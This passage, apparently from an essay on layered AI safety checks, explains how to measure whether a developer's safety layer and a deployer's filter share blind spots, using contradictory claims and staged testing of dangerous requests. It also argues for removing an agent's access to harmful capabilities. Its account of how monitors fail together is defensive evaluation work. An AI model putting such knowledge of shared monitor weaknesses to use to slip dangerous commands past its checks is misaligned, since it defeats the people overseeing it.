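Contradictions can reveal shared errors even when nobody has labelled the cases. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they share an error. Nobody needs to know which claim is true to count it. A deployer could ask its checks whether a command deletes customer data and, separately, whether it leaves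 the data intact. The method gives only a minimum count, because two models can accept the same false claim without contradicting themselves. In three of the collections of claims, it found between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, after an adjustment for their tendency to answer "yes".

Good layers need a much larger test. If each layer misses 1% of dangerous requests and the misses are independent, both layers will miss about one request in 10,000. To save effort, the companies can run all 10,000 requests through the developer's layer first and give the deployer's filter only the 100 or so that get past it. Missing about one of those would be consistent with independence, while missing ten would clearly show that the layers share a weakness.

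Even this is not enough for the rarest and most serious harms. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. A deployer that needs such a low rate should remove the agent's access to whatever could cause the harm, so that safety does not depend on two models detecting the same danger.
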